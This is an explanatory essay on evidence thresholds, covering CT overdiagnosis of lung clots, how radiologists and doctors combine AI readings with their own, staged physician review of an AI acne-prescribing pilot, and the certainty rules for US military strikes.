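*Overdiagnosis* means diagnosing a condition when the diagnosis brings the patient no net benefit, for instance because the condition would never have caused harm. Unlike in a false alarm, the clot may be real. False alarms add to the problem when doctors scan patients who are unlikely to have a clot. Among patients with a 5% chance of a clot, about half of the positive scans would be wrong, given the sensitivity and specificity above.

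Wiener and colleagues compared US figures from 1998, when hospitals began to adopt the new scanners, and 2006:

| Per 100,000 adults | 1998 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed lung clots | 62.1 | 112.3 |
| Deaths from lung clots | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Hospital patients with clots and presumed complications of anticoagulants | 3.1 | 5.3 |

Even if CT caused the whole fall in deaths, there were about 125 extra diagnoses and five or six extra complications for each death avoided. The expected drop in deaths from missed clots is barely visible in these figures, which come from discharge records and death certificates that are often inaccurate. As detection got better, doctors may also have attributed more deaths to clots, which would hide a real improvement.

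Part of the rise in diagnoses would have happened even if doctors had kept their old threshold, because the new test detects smaller clots. *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography vs ventilation-perfusion lung scanning* (2007), a randomised trial of 1,417 patients with a fairly high risk of a clot, allows a rough estimate of how much. Doctors diagnosed clots in 19.2% of patients assigned to CT and 14.2% of those assigned to the older scan, a ratio of 1.35. If that ratio held nationally, replacing every older scan with CT would have raised diagnoses by about 35%. Diagnoses actually rose by 80%, so wider testing probably accounts for much of the rest.

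The trial is also the best evidence that many of the extra clots were harmless. A gap of five percentage points implies that the older scan missed about 36 clots among its 716 patients. If half of those had recurred within three months, about 18 patients would have come back with a new clot. Only six did, one of whom died, while two patients in the CT group came back with a new clot. But the true gap could have been as small as 1.1 points, which would mean about eight missed clots and four expected recurrences, so the trial doesn't rule out that some of the extra clots were dangerous.

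Most of the doubt concerns *subsegmental* clots, which lie in the smallest arteries visible on a scan. Wiener and colleagues estimate that they make up about 15% of positive CT results, though the figure was only 3.8% at the three British hospitals. In studies that Wiener and colleagues cite, none of 65 patients who were not given anticoagulants had another lung clot or died within three months. In the largest series of treated patients, 5.3% had major bleeding and 0.7% had another clot. But doctors chose which patients to leave untreated, and presumably chose those they worried about least.

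Harmless clots also change the thresholds. The earlier example assumed that treating a detected case is worth 4 on average, however good the test. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes this from cases where the value of treatment is linked to the probability of disease. If the additional clots are so mild that the average benefit falls from 4 to 1, the testing threshold for the 95% test rises from 1.8% to 7%, slightly above the threshold for the weaker test. Doctors should then need as much evidence before scanning as they did with the old technology.

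Later evidence has made it harder to dismiss small clots. In a trial McKenna covered in Physician's Weekly, patients with subsegmental clots who received no anticoagulants had more new clots than the researchers expected. This result doesn't show whether treatment would have done more good than harm. *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation For low-risk patiEnts with isolated SubSegmental Pulmonary Embolism* is testing that by randomly giving low-risk patients an anticoagulant or a placebo, and was still listed in its registry as recruiting in May 2026. *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots* suggests treating patients at higher risk and considering observation for carefully selected others.

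Doctors also miss dangerous clots. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that undiagnosed lung clots caused 59% of the 370,000 deaths linked to clotting disease in six European countries in 2004. A general cut in testing would add to those deaths.

### Rules for deciding whom to scan

Decision rules require some independent evidence before a scan. A doctor first estimates the probability of a clot, often with a score based on symptoms and history. If the probability isn't high, the next step is a *D-dimer* test, which measures a substance that clots release as they break down. A low level makes a clot very unlikely. The test is cheap, but its specificity is only about 40%, so many people without clots test positive and get scanned. *PrEdictive value of coMbined pre-test proBability and blOod gas anaLysis* reports that up to 95% of scans are negative in low-probability patients with a positive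 D-dimer.

The PERC rule is meant to spare some patients that first blood test. It has eight criteria, such as being under 50 and having had no earlier clot. A patient who already seems unlikely to have a clot and meets all eight needs no further tests. In a French randomised trial described by Roy and colleagues, using the rule cut the share of patients who had a CT scan from 23% to 13% without compromising safety.

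Other rules change the D-dimer level that triggers a scan. Levels rise naturally with age, so one rule raises the cutoff for people over 50. Among patients over 75, this increased the share who could avoid a scan from 6% to 30%. The YEARS rule doubles the usual cutoff for patients who have no sign of a clot in the leg, are not coughing up blood and have symptoms that something other than a lung clot is more likely to explain. These patients are less likely to have a clot, so doctors using the rule need stronger evidence before scanning them. In a study of 3,465 patients, 46% avoided a scan, compared with 39% under the age-adjusted rule. Only 0.61% of the patients in whom doctors had ruled out a clot developed one in the next three months.

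The safety of these rules depends on the base rate of clots. In some European studies where clots were more common, over 5% of patients who met all eight PERC criteria had one. Cancer patients are also a hard case because their risk of clots is higher and their D-dimer levels are less informative. HealthDesk's *Embolia polmonare e cancro* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 698 such patients in which 22% of those assigned to the YEARS rule avoided a scan. Among patients whose doctors had ruled out a clot, 1.8% of the YEARS group later had a clot or died of one, compared with 5.5% of those sent straight to CT.

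The American guideline of February 2026 accepts the YEARS rule and the age-adjusted cutoff for patients with less than a 50% chance of a clot, according to Medical Dialogues' *AHA/ACC Guideline Updates*. But American doctors have often ignored earlier rules. *D-Dimer Use and Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis in Emergency Units* cites reports that as many as 38% to 55% of low-probability patients had a CT scan without a D-dimer test or after a negative one. Some hospitals built the rules into their ordering software. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which software prompts and feedback made doctors follow the guidelines more closely but did not reduce the number of scans.

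## AI that reads scans and advises doctors

A doctor has to interpret the images a CT scanner produces. Newer software also interprets them, and gives the doctor a probability of disease or marks a suspicious spot. The doctor then has to judge how much the software's reading adds to their own reading of the same image.

### Two readings of one X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They read some cases from the image alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's predictions and some with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. For each abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.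 Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did pay attention to the predictions, since their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, and they took about 4% longer per case. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

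The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was nearly certain that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse on average by seeing more of it, so the losses must come from mistakes in combining the two readings. Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the answers:

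log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + 0.88 × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The correct weight for each is 1. With a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8. The alarm experiments found the same neglect of good advice. It wastes information, but by itself it can't make a decision worse, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, but too little.

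The harm comes from a second mistake, which economists call *correlation neglect*. The equation fits best if radiologists treat the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give figures that show how much it can matter. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. A second, independent flag raises it to 83%. But if the same harmless shadow misleads both of them, the second flag is worth far less:

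| How the AI's flags relate to the doctor's | True probability after two flags | Probability if the doctor assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 83% |
| AI repeats half of the doctor's false alarms and 90% of the correct flags | 11% | 83% |
| AI always flags the same patients | 6.5% | 83% |

Double counting can move a doctor in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. For one patient, a radiologist estimates the probability at 30% and the AI estimates it at 25%. If the AI's figure already reflects everything the radiologist saw, the right answer is 25%. But because 25% is well above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence raises the estimate to 56%. With the weights in the equation, the result is 39%.

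That difference can change what happens to the patient. The median radiologist's choices implied that a needless follow-up was half as bad as a missed abnormality, which puts the evidence threshold at about 33%. Without the AI, the radiologist in the example would have sent this patient home. With the AI, the radiologist should still do so, but recommends a follow-up because counting the same evidence twice pushes their estimate above the unchanged threshold. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those cases, the AI did make the radiologists less accurate.

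### When a weak AI does harm

Amin and colleagues work out how much overlap it takes for AI help to backfire. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from background knowledge, their own evidence and the AI's output, and wrongly treats the last two as independent. The strength of each source (B, D and A respectively) is the inverse of the variance of its error. If v is the share of the AI's information that the person already has, the AI reduces the person's average squared error only when

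A > (B + D) × (2v − 1).

Even a weak AI helps if the doctor already has less than half of its information, but it does harm if this overlap is more than half. Suppose the overlap is 70%, and the doctor's background knowledge and own evidence each have a strength of 1. The AI then helps only once its strength reaches 0.8. At about 1.06, it overtakes the doctor it is assisting, and using the AI alone becomes the better choice. So at this overlap, the two work best together only while the AI is about as good as the doctor. If the overlap is above 75%, combining them is never the best choice.

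Real radiologists probably lose less from a weak AI, and gain less from a strong one, than the doctor in the model, who gives the AI full weight. But Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their data. For one of the conditions they studied, if missed abnormalities are harmful enough, the best policy is to send about half of the cases to a radiologist, mostly without the AI's prediction, and leave the rest to the AI. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a stronger system would presumably handle a larger share.

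Another remedy, which Moehring suggested to Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, is to train the AI to focus on information that its users are not already considering. Such an AI might be less accurate by itself but more useful to a doctor.

### Prompts, missing prompts and wrong ratings

Many tools mark a spot on the image and give no probability. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested how such marks affect people searching for something rare. The participants were students she had taught to recognise a few tumours, so the results may not apply to radiologists. In each condition, each student searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those 100, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent from 20. It also appeared on a quarter of the images without cancer.

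The students' response criterion was lowest when the box correctly marked a cancer and highest when a cancer had no box. False alarms rose when a box appeared on a healthy image. An ideal observer would do much the same, because a box raised the chance that an image contained a cancer from 10% to 26%, and its absence lowered it to 3%.

Students also missed fewer cancers when they had to give an answer before seeing the box (21%) than when the box appeared with the image (29%), with no clear change in false alarms. The improvement came mostly from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, students who answered first missed slightly more cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. In another experiment, students could choose whether to see the box, and they asked for it on only 34% of images.

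Radiologists are also vulnerable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
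|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are alarming, but they compare good advice with bad advice and don't show how the same people would have rated the images without advice. The figures also imply that the inexperienced readers got about 62% of the 40 test cases right, while copying every suggestion would have given them 70%. They followed many of the wrong suggestions and still rejected too many of the right ones.

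An AI tool can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Some drop is reasonable, because the absence of a prompt from a good tool is evidence that there is no cancer. Whether a drop this large was reasonable depends on how often the tool misses cancers, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of its errors.

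Nurses showed the same pattern with a tool that predicts emergencies. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about ten intensive-care patients. They distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the AI's best predictions than without the AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. The size of the loss is a poor guide to ordinary shifts, where the worst predictions may be rare. But the AI did poorly on some cases that the nurses handled easily by themselves, and its wrong predictions led them to misjudge those as well.

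An AI's agreement can also make people more confident without giving them a reason to be. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they gave mixed reasons, one being that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

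### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to them, but not whether a tool does more good than harm at its normal error rate. Two large breast-screening programmes in different countries have tested that. In both countries, two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram, and clinics *recall* women with suspicious findings for further tests.

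In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the AI's findings as an aid. Sánchez gives the results:

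| MASAI | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Recalls, first 80,000 women | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, first 80,000 women | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% less reading, and healthy women were no more likely to be recalled. This is close to the best result one could hope for from a better tool, because the reduced checking did patients no measurable harm.

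Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are the most informative measure because they include those that both the AI and the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial increase.

The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers would either have turned up at a later screening or been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the patient, as with the smallest clots on lung scans. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* regards finding most of them as a real benefit, because they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers are harmless too, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

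Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious, it had a "safety net" alert that appeared only if the radiologist had read the images and was about to pass them as clear. The software showed nothing for examinations in between.

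With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. Recalls of women without cancer therefore fell from 32.6 to 30.7 per 1,000, although the change in the overall recall rate could have been due to chance.

Radiologists used their own judgement when the safety net alerted them, rejecting just over half of its 2,233 alerts. The alerts they accepted led to 541 recalls, of which 204 (38%) found a cancer, compared with 15% of recalls in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of the rejected alerts had correctly flagged a cancer.

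The "normal" tags had the opposite effect on effort. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on an untagged one. They still recalled 1,905 women with normal tags and found cancer in 20 of them, about one in 95. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged images, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and cancer detection would still have been 17% higher. Based on these figures, radiologists could have demanded more evidence before recalling a woman with a normal tag, or stopped reading such images altogether, though not reading them would have meant missing those 20 cancers.

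One reason for caution about PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, often after seeing the tag, and many preferred other software for difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but a correction is weaker than random assignment. Another reason is that, of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance, and the study has not yet reported interval cancers.

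One likely reason AI helped here and not in the chest X-ray experiment is that PRAIM's software showed a result only when its confidence was high. Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain predictions were the ones that hurt radiologists' performance. The safety net also appeared only after the radiologist's own reading, as in Kunar's more successful condition, and a mark on an image is easy to check. The mammography systems may also have been better.

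When AI sorts scans by risk, it can give radiologists a list with more cancers than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously lower their criterion in response. That would be correct for that list, but it would become a problem if they kept the lower criterion for ordinary lists.

### Colonoscopy and the harmless polyp

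During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called polyps and usually removes them on the spot. Some are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the live video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. In the first trial, the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, few of which would ever have become cancer.

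Doctors using AI also remove more polyps that are not adenomas. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan et al., 2023) pooled 21 randomised trials and found 0.52 such removals per procedure with AI and 0.34 without it. A doctor who sees a marked polyp has little reason to leave it, because removal takes a minute and a missed adenoma could be fatal. By the cost formula, a low threshold is right as long as each removal is nearly harmless. But the burden continues after the procedure, because patients with more adenomas have to return for colonoscopies more often.

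Guideline bodies disagree about whether to use AI routinely in colonoscopy. In 2025 a panel convened by the medical journal *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against it, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against. Both accepted that AI finds more adenomas. But no trial had followed patients long enough to count cancers, so the panels had to weigh an uncertain and probably small reduction in cancer against more removals and more follow-up. People who value these differently can reach different conclusions from the same trials.

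Using AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The doctors may have become used to waiting for a prompt. But the study had no control group, and the centres may have chosen different kinds of patient for colonoscopies with and without AI.

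### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give a full diagnosis, with reasons. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like the radiologists, these physicians gained little from a tool that performed better than they did. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but they don't help doctors who disregard their output.

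A later trial tested the opposite danger, that doctors would follow bad advice. Forty-four physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's advice on half of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the physicians who received unaltered advice. Some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice, because no group worked without the model. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

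In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by about as much in each case, so people may not be persuaded because the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice matters more than its source. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. If so, doctors have less reason to check a language model's advice than a spot marked by a scan-reading tool, and failing to check it does more harm.

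### How much a staged review can detect

Someone still has to notice when a tool performs badly, which is hard for doctors who see one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

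*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Under a planned schedule of checks, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, so most mistakes should be mild and reversible. This justifies a lower evidence threshold than for stronger drugs.

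If a share e of decisions are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one in n reviews is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

| True error rate | Chance of finding an error in 100 reviews | In 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

The first stage can therefore reveal a plainly unfit tool and stop its mistakes before they reach a patient, but it can't establish that serious errors are rare. Even 500 reviews with no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%, or 600 patients in every 100,000. Small groups of patients get even less scrutiny. If 1% of patients have a condition that makes a treatment unsuitable, the first 500 will include about five.

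The size of the weekly sample limits what it can detect. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a software update raises the error rate from almost nothing to 1%. The physician would have an 18% chance of seeing an error each week. On average, the first one would turn up after five or six weeks, by which time about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The physician might not recognize a trend from a single error. A larger sample, or one that concentrates on unusual patients and the weeks after an update, would reveal the problem sooner.

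All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises an error on sight. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, a physician who recognises only half of the errors has a 39% chance of catching at least one in the first 100 cases, instead of 63%. And if the physician sees only the information the AI had, both may make the same error, for example when a patient mistakes rosacea for acne and describes it that way. Their agreement would then not be independent evidence that the diagnosis is right. Examining some of the patients in person, or asking them a few weeks later whether the treatment had worked, would provide evidence that the AI did not have.

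## Precision weapons and the rules on how sure an attacker must be

Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong house, so international law and military policy set rules for how sure an attacker must be before firing.

A strike goes as intended only if the weapon lands on its aim point and the aim point is a lawful target. Better weapon precision makes a hit more likely but doesn't affect whether the target is lawful. Choosing a lawful target depends on intelligence, which may now include AI-generated targets.

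Suppose attackers choose the right target 80% of the time and their bombs hit the aim point 70% of the time. Out of 100 bombs, 56 hit a lawful target, 14 hit a misidentified target, and 30 miss. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 95%, 76 hit a lawful target, 19 hit a misidentified one, and only five miss. This is probably a large improvement, because stray bombs endanger everyone nearby. But a fifth of the bombs that hit their aim point still strike a misidentified target, and the number of these mistakes rises from 14 to 19.

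In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed 1,311 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria for the New York Times. She found that precision bombs nearly always hit their aim points, but that the military often misidentified civilians or failed to notice them. The Pentagon recorded misidentification as a factor in 4% of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. Those sites were not a random sample, but the military had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, so it had little chance of learning that it had hit the wrong people. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan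 to misidentification.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

Most of the written rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that the United States signed but never ratified. According to a tribunal's summary quoted by Case Matrix Network, a legal database, Article 50(1) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) extends a similar presumption to houses, schools and other places that normally have a civilian use. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The rule of *proportionality* also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

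What is feasible depends on the attacker's equipment. A force with surveillance drones overhead can check much more than one without them, so better tools can increase the amount of evidence the law requires.

None of these articles gives a probability. The threshold formula alone would sometimes allow attacks on people who are very likely to be civilians. If a car bomb would kill 100 people and a mistaken strike would kill ten, the formula allows a strike once the chance that the target is a bomber exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. Article 50(1) rules out a strike at that threshold, because there is plainly doubt about someone who is 91% likely to be a civilian. It's much less clear what the article requires when the chance that the person is a civilian is 20% or 5%.

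Lawyers usually ask whether a "reasonable commander" would have made the same decision with the same information. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* calls this standard relatively subjective and notes that it leaves commanders considerable discretion. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, gives the example of a commander who can't tell whether the expected civilian losses would be excessive. She could attack because she isn't confident that they would be, or hold back because she isn't confident that they wouldn't be. A commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross allows her "a fairly broad margin of judgment", but that margin doesn't settle which she should do.

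The United States has changed its guidance for cases where civilian status is in doubt. According to Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*, the 2016 version of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual said that no legal presumption of civilian status existed. An earlier essay in Just Security noted that the then 1,236-page manual never discussed the duty to verify targets, although the US Army's 1956 field manual had required attackers to take "all reasonable steps" to do so.

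The 2023 revision added both. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise, as quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* on Articles of War, a West Point website. Critics had objected that a presumption could put civilians in more danger, perhaps because fighters would gain more by posing as civilians. The new wording doesn't specify how strongly the information must point to a military target. Contributors to Articles of War disagree about whether it changes what American forces were already doing.

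Legal scholars also disagree about whether there should be a fixed level of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to a single threshold for certainty, and Schmitt later wrote in Articles of War that "some doubt is not always an obstacle to attack". In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn wants the law to address how much information a commander needs, using American constitutional law on searches as a model. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that outside active war zones, the law alone may require nearly as much certainty as the strictest American policy.

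A flexible standard fits the cost formula, since the harm from not attacking a real target varies enormously. But it also makes errors of judgement hard to prove, because "reasonable" belief sets no figure to check results against. If a force instead had to be 95% sure of its targets and investigators found that a fifth of them were civilians, its judgement would clearly be at fault.

### American rules outside war zones

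For strikes outside active war zones, US presidents have set rules that are usually considered stricter than the law. In May 2013 Barack Obama announced that such strikes would require "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. Until then, according to Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, American forces had worked to a looser standard of "reasonable certainty", which tolerated some civilian deaths. Officials told them that the new standard had come into use 18 to 30 months before the speech. Later presidents changed the rules three times:

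| Rules | Who could be a target | Required certainty of no civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | A person who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" and whom forces could not feasibly capture, with near certainty about identity | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | No need for an imminent threat; lower-level militants also allowed | Near certainty, with exceptions |
| Biden, 2022 | A member of an approved terrorist group, with near certainty about membership | Near certainty |
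| Trump, 2025 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

The phrase "near certainty" appears in every version of the rules, but the facts it applies to changed. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules* explains that the 2017 rules kept the standard for civilian casualties but dropped the requirement of an imminent threat. Showing that someone belongs to an armed group takes much less evidence than showing that they are about to attack Americans. A government can therefore make strikes easier to approve without lowering the stated level of certainty.

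An administration can also make exceptions to its rules. Middle East Eye reports that the first Trump administration often did so, and accepted "reasonable certainty" when the civilians at risk were adult men. Biden's rules required the president's approval for most strikes, according to Kokotakis (2023), and did not apply in Iraq or Syria.

Trump rescinded Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) describes them as the governing policy since then. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the change widened the range of people commanders could target. The White House also lists "precision strikes" on drug trafficking organisations in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific since September 2025, but does not state how sure forces must be that a target belongs to such an organisation.

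Drones and missiles improved throughout these years, while the rules became stricter, looser, stricter and looser again. So better technology doesn't automatically lower the threshold, and presidents can raise it.

### Whether precision leads to more strikes

More precise weapons can still make it easier to choose force, even if the rule stays the same. American planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill and compare the figure with a limit, the *noncombatant cutoff value*. Suppose the limit is one death per strike. An army has 100 targets in open country, where its bombs would kill one civilian each on average, and 400 in towns, where they would kill five. It can attack only the targets in open country, killing about 100 civilians. A new missile then cuts the expected deaths at every target by 80%, to 0.2 in open country and one in the towns. All 500 strikes are now within the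 limit, and together they kill about 420 civilians.

The same 100 strikes with the new missile would have killed 20, so the offset is 500%. Nobody relaxed the rule, but it limited deaths per strike, not the number of strikes. Whether total harm rose also depends on what the other 400 targets would have done if left alone, and whether the force would otherwise have attacked them by deadlier means.

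Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, told Khan that the military uses precision weapons such as Hellfire missiles "so we can make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before", not to reduce the risk to civilians. Lewis had studied the military's civilian casualty records, so his opinion carries some weight. But a direct test of his claim would need a list of the strikes that commanders would have refused to approve with older weapons, and nobody publishes one.

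Drones also spare the attacker's own troops. Raman and colleagues describe this as a *moral hazard*, in which people take more risk when others bear the cost. It resembles risk compensation by drivers, with the people under the drones bearing the risk as pedestrians do. In the early years, they write, the US was willing to carry out "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour merely looked like terrorism, such as young men doing jumping jacks at an apparent training camp. Such strikes relied on weak evidence about who the targets were. Obama later acknowledged that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

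Defenders reply that precise weapons spare people whom cruder ones would kill, and that a drone crew can watch for hours and wait for a better moment. Khan describes strikes that could destroy one section of a house and leave the rest standing. She also describes a 2016 attack in Mosul in which a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians, partly because the officer in charge was saving more precise weapons for later. In War on the Rocks, a researcher who interviewed 116 residents of Pakistan's tribal belt, where most of the drone strikes in the country took place, reports that two-thirds supported the strikes and that most said they usually killed only militants. By contrast, 94% of Pakistanis in a 2012 poll said drones killed too many civilians. The researcher's sample is small, but the people in it had more direct experience of the strikes than most Pakistanis.

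Ground troops make mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He gave permission to fire, and two of his own men were wounded.

Strike counts give some support to the moral hazard argument. Obama authorised one strike every 5.4 days outside declared war zones, ten times the rate of George W. Bush. Drones had become more capable and more available, but the US was also sending more troops to Afghanistan and using strikes in neighbouring Pakistan to support them. In the first three months of Trump's presidency, the rate rose to about one a day, according to the Stimson Center. The technology can hardly have changed that much so quickly, so most of the increase must have come from political decisions.

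Totals across all battlefields show a similar jump. Common Dreams (2021) gives 1,878 drone strikes in Obama's eight years and 2,243 in Trump's first two. These figures evidently include war zones, since 1,878 strikes in eight years is one every 1.6 days.

Raman and colleagues tested the effect of a stricter threshold using strikes in Pakistan recorded by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. They dated the change in practice to July 2011. The first two rows below use the midpoints of the Bureau's estimates, and the last two follow from their totals:

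| Drone strikes in Pakistan | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilians killed | 607 | 90 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Others killed per strike | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Civilian deaths per strike fell by more than three-quarters, while other deaths per strike fell by an eighth. If the later strikes had killed civilians at the earlier rate, about 295 more civilians would have died. Raman and colleagues estimated the number at 320 using a simulation.

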